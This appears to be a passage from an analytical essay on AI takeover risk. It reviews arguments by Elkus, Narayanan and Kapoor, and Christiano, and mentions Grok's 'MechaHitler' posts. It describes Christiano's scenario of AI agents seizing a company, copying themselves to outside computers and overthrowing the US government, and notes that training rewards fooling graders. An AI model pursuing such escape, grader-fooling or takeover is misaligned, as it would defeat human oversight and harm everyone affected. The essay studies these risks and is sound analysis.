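One of Hoel's readers objected that his claim depends heavily on the word "consistently". Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great had no guarantee of success, though both started with far more than a single worker. If a machine won one time in ten, Hoel would be right that it had no sure winning move, but building it would still be a terrible gamble. Another reader thought people were more likely to hand over control because the machine made better decisions. The machine would then begin the game with many of humanity's bases. Hoel's argument is convincing for a lone agent that starts with nothing, but it applies to only one of the four routes.

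Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, that even an agent with great resources runs into what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, meaning wrong information, broken equipment and people who don't do what the plan requires. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it almost alone and depended on spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. A machine that relied on human helpers would also have to deal with liars, cheats and people who changed their minds.

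People already trick automated systems. Elkus describes Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trigger surge pricing, and websites that earn money from fake clicks. As deceptive software improves, people will be able to use it against a machine too. He grants that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios, but he complains that only the humans in them run into difficulties.

Friction is a fair objection to stories in which every step of the machine's plan works. But it would also slow the people trying to stop the machine, who would have to agree on what was happening and act together across companies and countries. Friction does the most harm to plans that need many people to behave exactly as predicted. A machine that accumulated money slowly and could recover from mistakes would be less affected.

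The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate power from intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment and, like Grace, trace human power to technology more than to better brains. AI is part of that technology, so people who use it become more powerful too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society can limit AI systems' power without limiting their intelligence, for example by restricting their permissions, monitoring them and building in ways to stop them.

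They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Critics reply that the least careful organisations matter most. In July 2025, an update made xAI's chatbot Grok praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. The company briefly restricted it. Less than a week after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The contract suggests that public evidence of unreliability may not keep a system out of important institutions for long, though it does not show that the military gave Grok a dangerous role.

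Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still holds despite this reply. If power comes from access, people can withhold access even from a very intelligent system. The dispute is over whether they will withhold it when competitors gain by being less careful.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano opened the first of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In a takeover, according to his definition quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems would be pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth as humans do now, and even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

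Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and later led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. Stressing that he spoke as a private citizen, he gave Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) shorter-term estimates. He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

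Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and a well over 10% chance of a takeover in that time. If such a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence built that fast would have a well over 30% chance of taking over. He evidently considers the step from intelligence to power likely enough to be frightening, but judging by these rough numbers, he does not treat it as certain.

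He expects such speed mainly because AI is doing more and more of AI research. He also cites the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. He expects trouble because training rewards a high score, which a system can also get by fooling whoever grades it. He doubts that the companies' risk assessments would detect a problem in time, and he thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

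*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes Christiano's takeover scenario. A group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of highly capable copies then take over the systems that run on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. This scenario combines the first two routes in the table, since the copies are both smarter than people and extremely numerous. It also meets the condition of access at the start, because the company has already let the agents use its computers.

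Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft, because otherwise a rival could steal the work and race ahead while they slowed down for safety. He acknowledges that few people share this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is sympathetic and notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016. The dangers Christiano describes are therefore mostly old predictions. The new evidence is about how fast AI is improving and how poorly companies protect it, and much less about whether a superintelligence could defeat organised opposition.

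Other experts are divided. Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event, said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. Amadori and colleagues describe a third group, whose members expect AI to replace people in some or most jobs but don't expect any machine or country to overpower the rest. Some of them do expect AI to concentrate wealth and political influence to an extreme degree.
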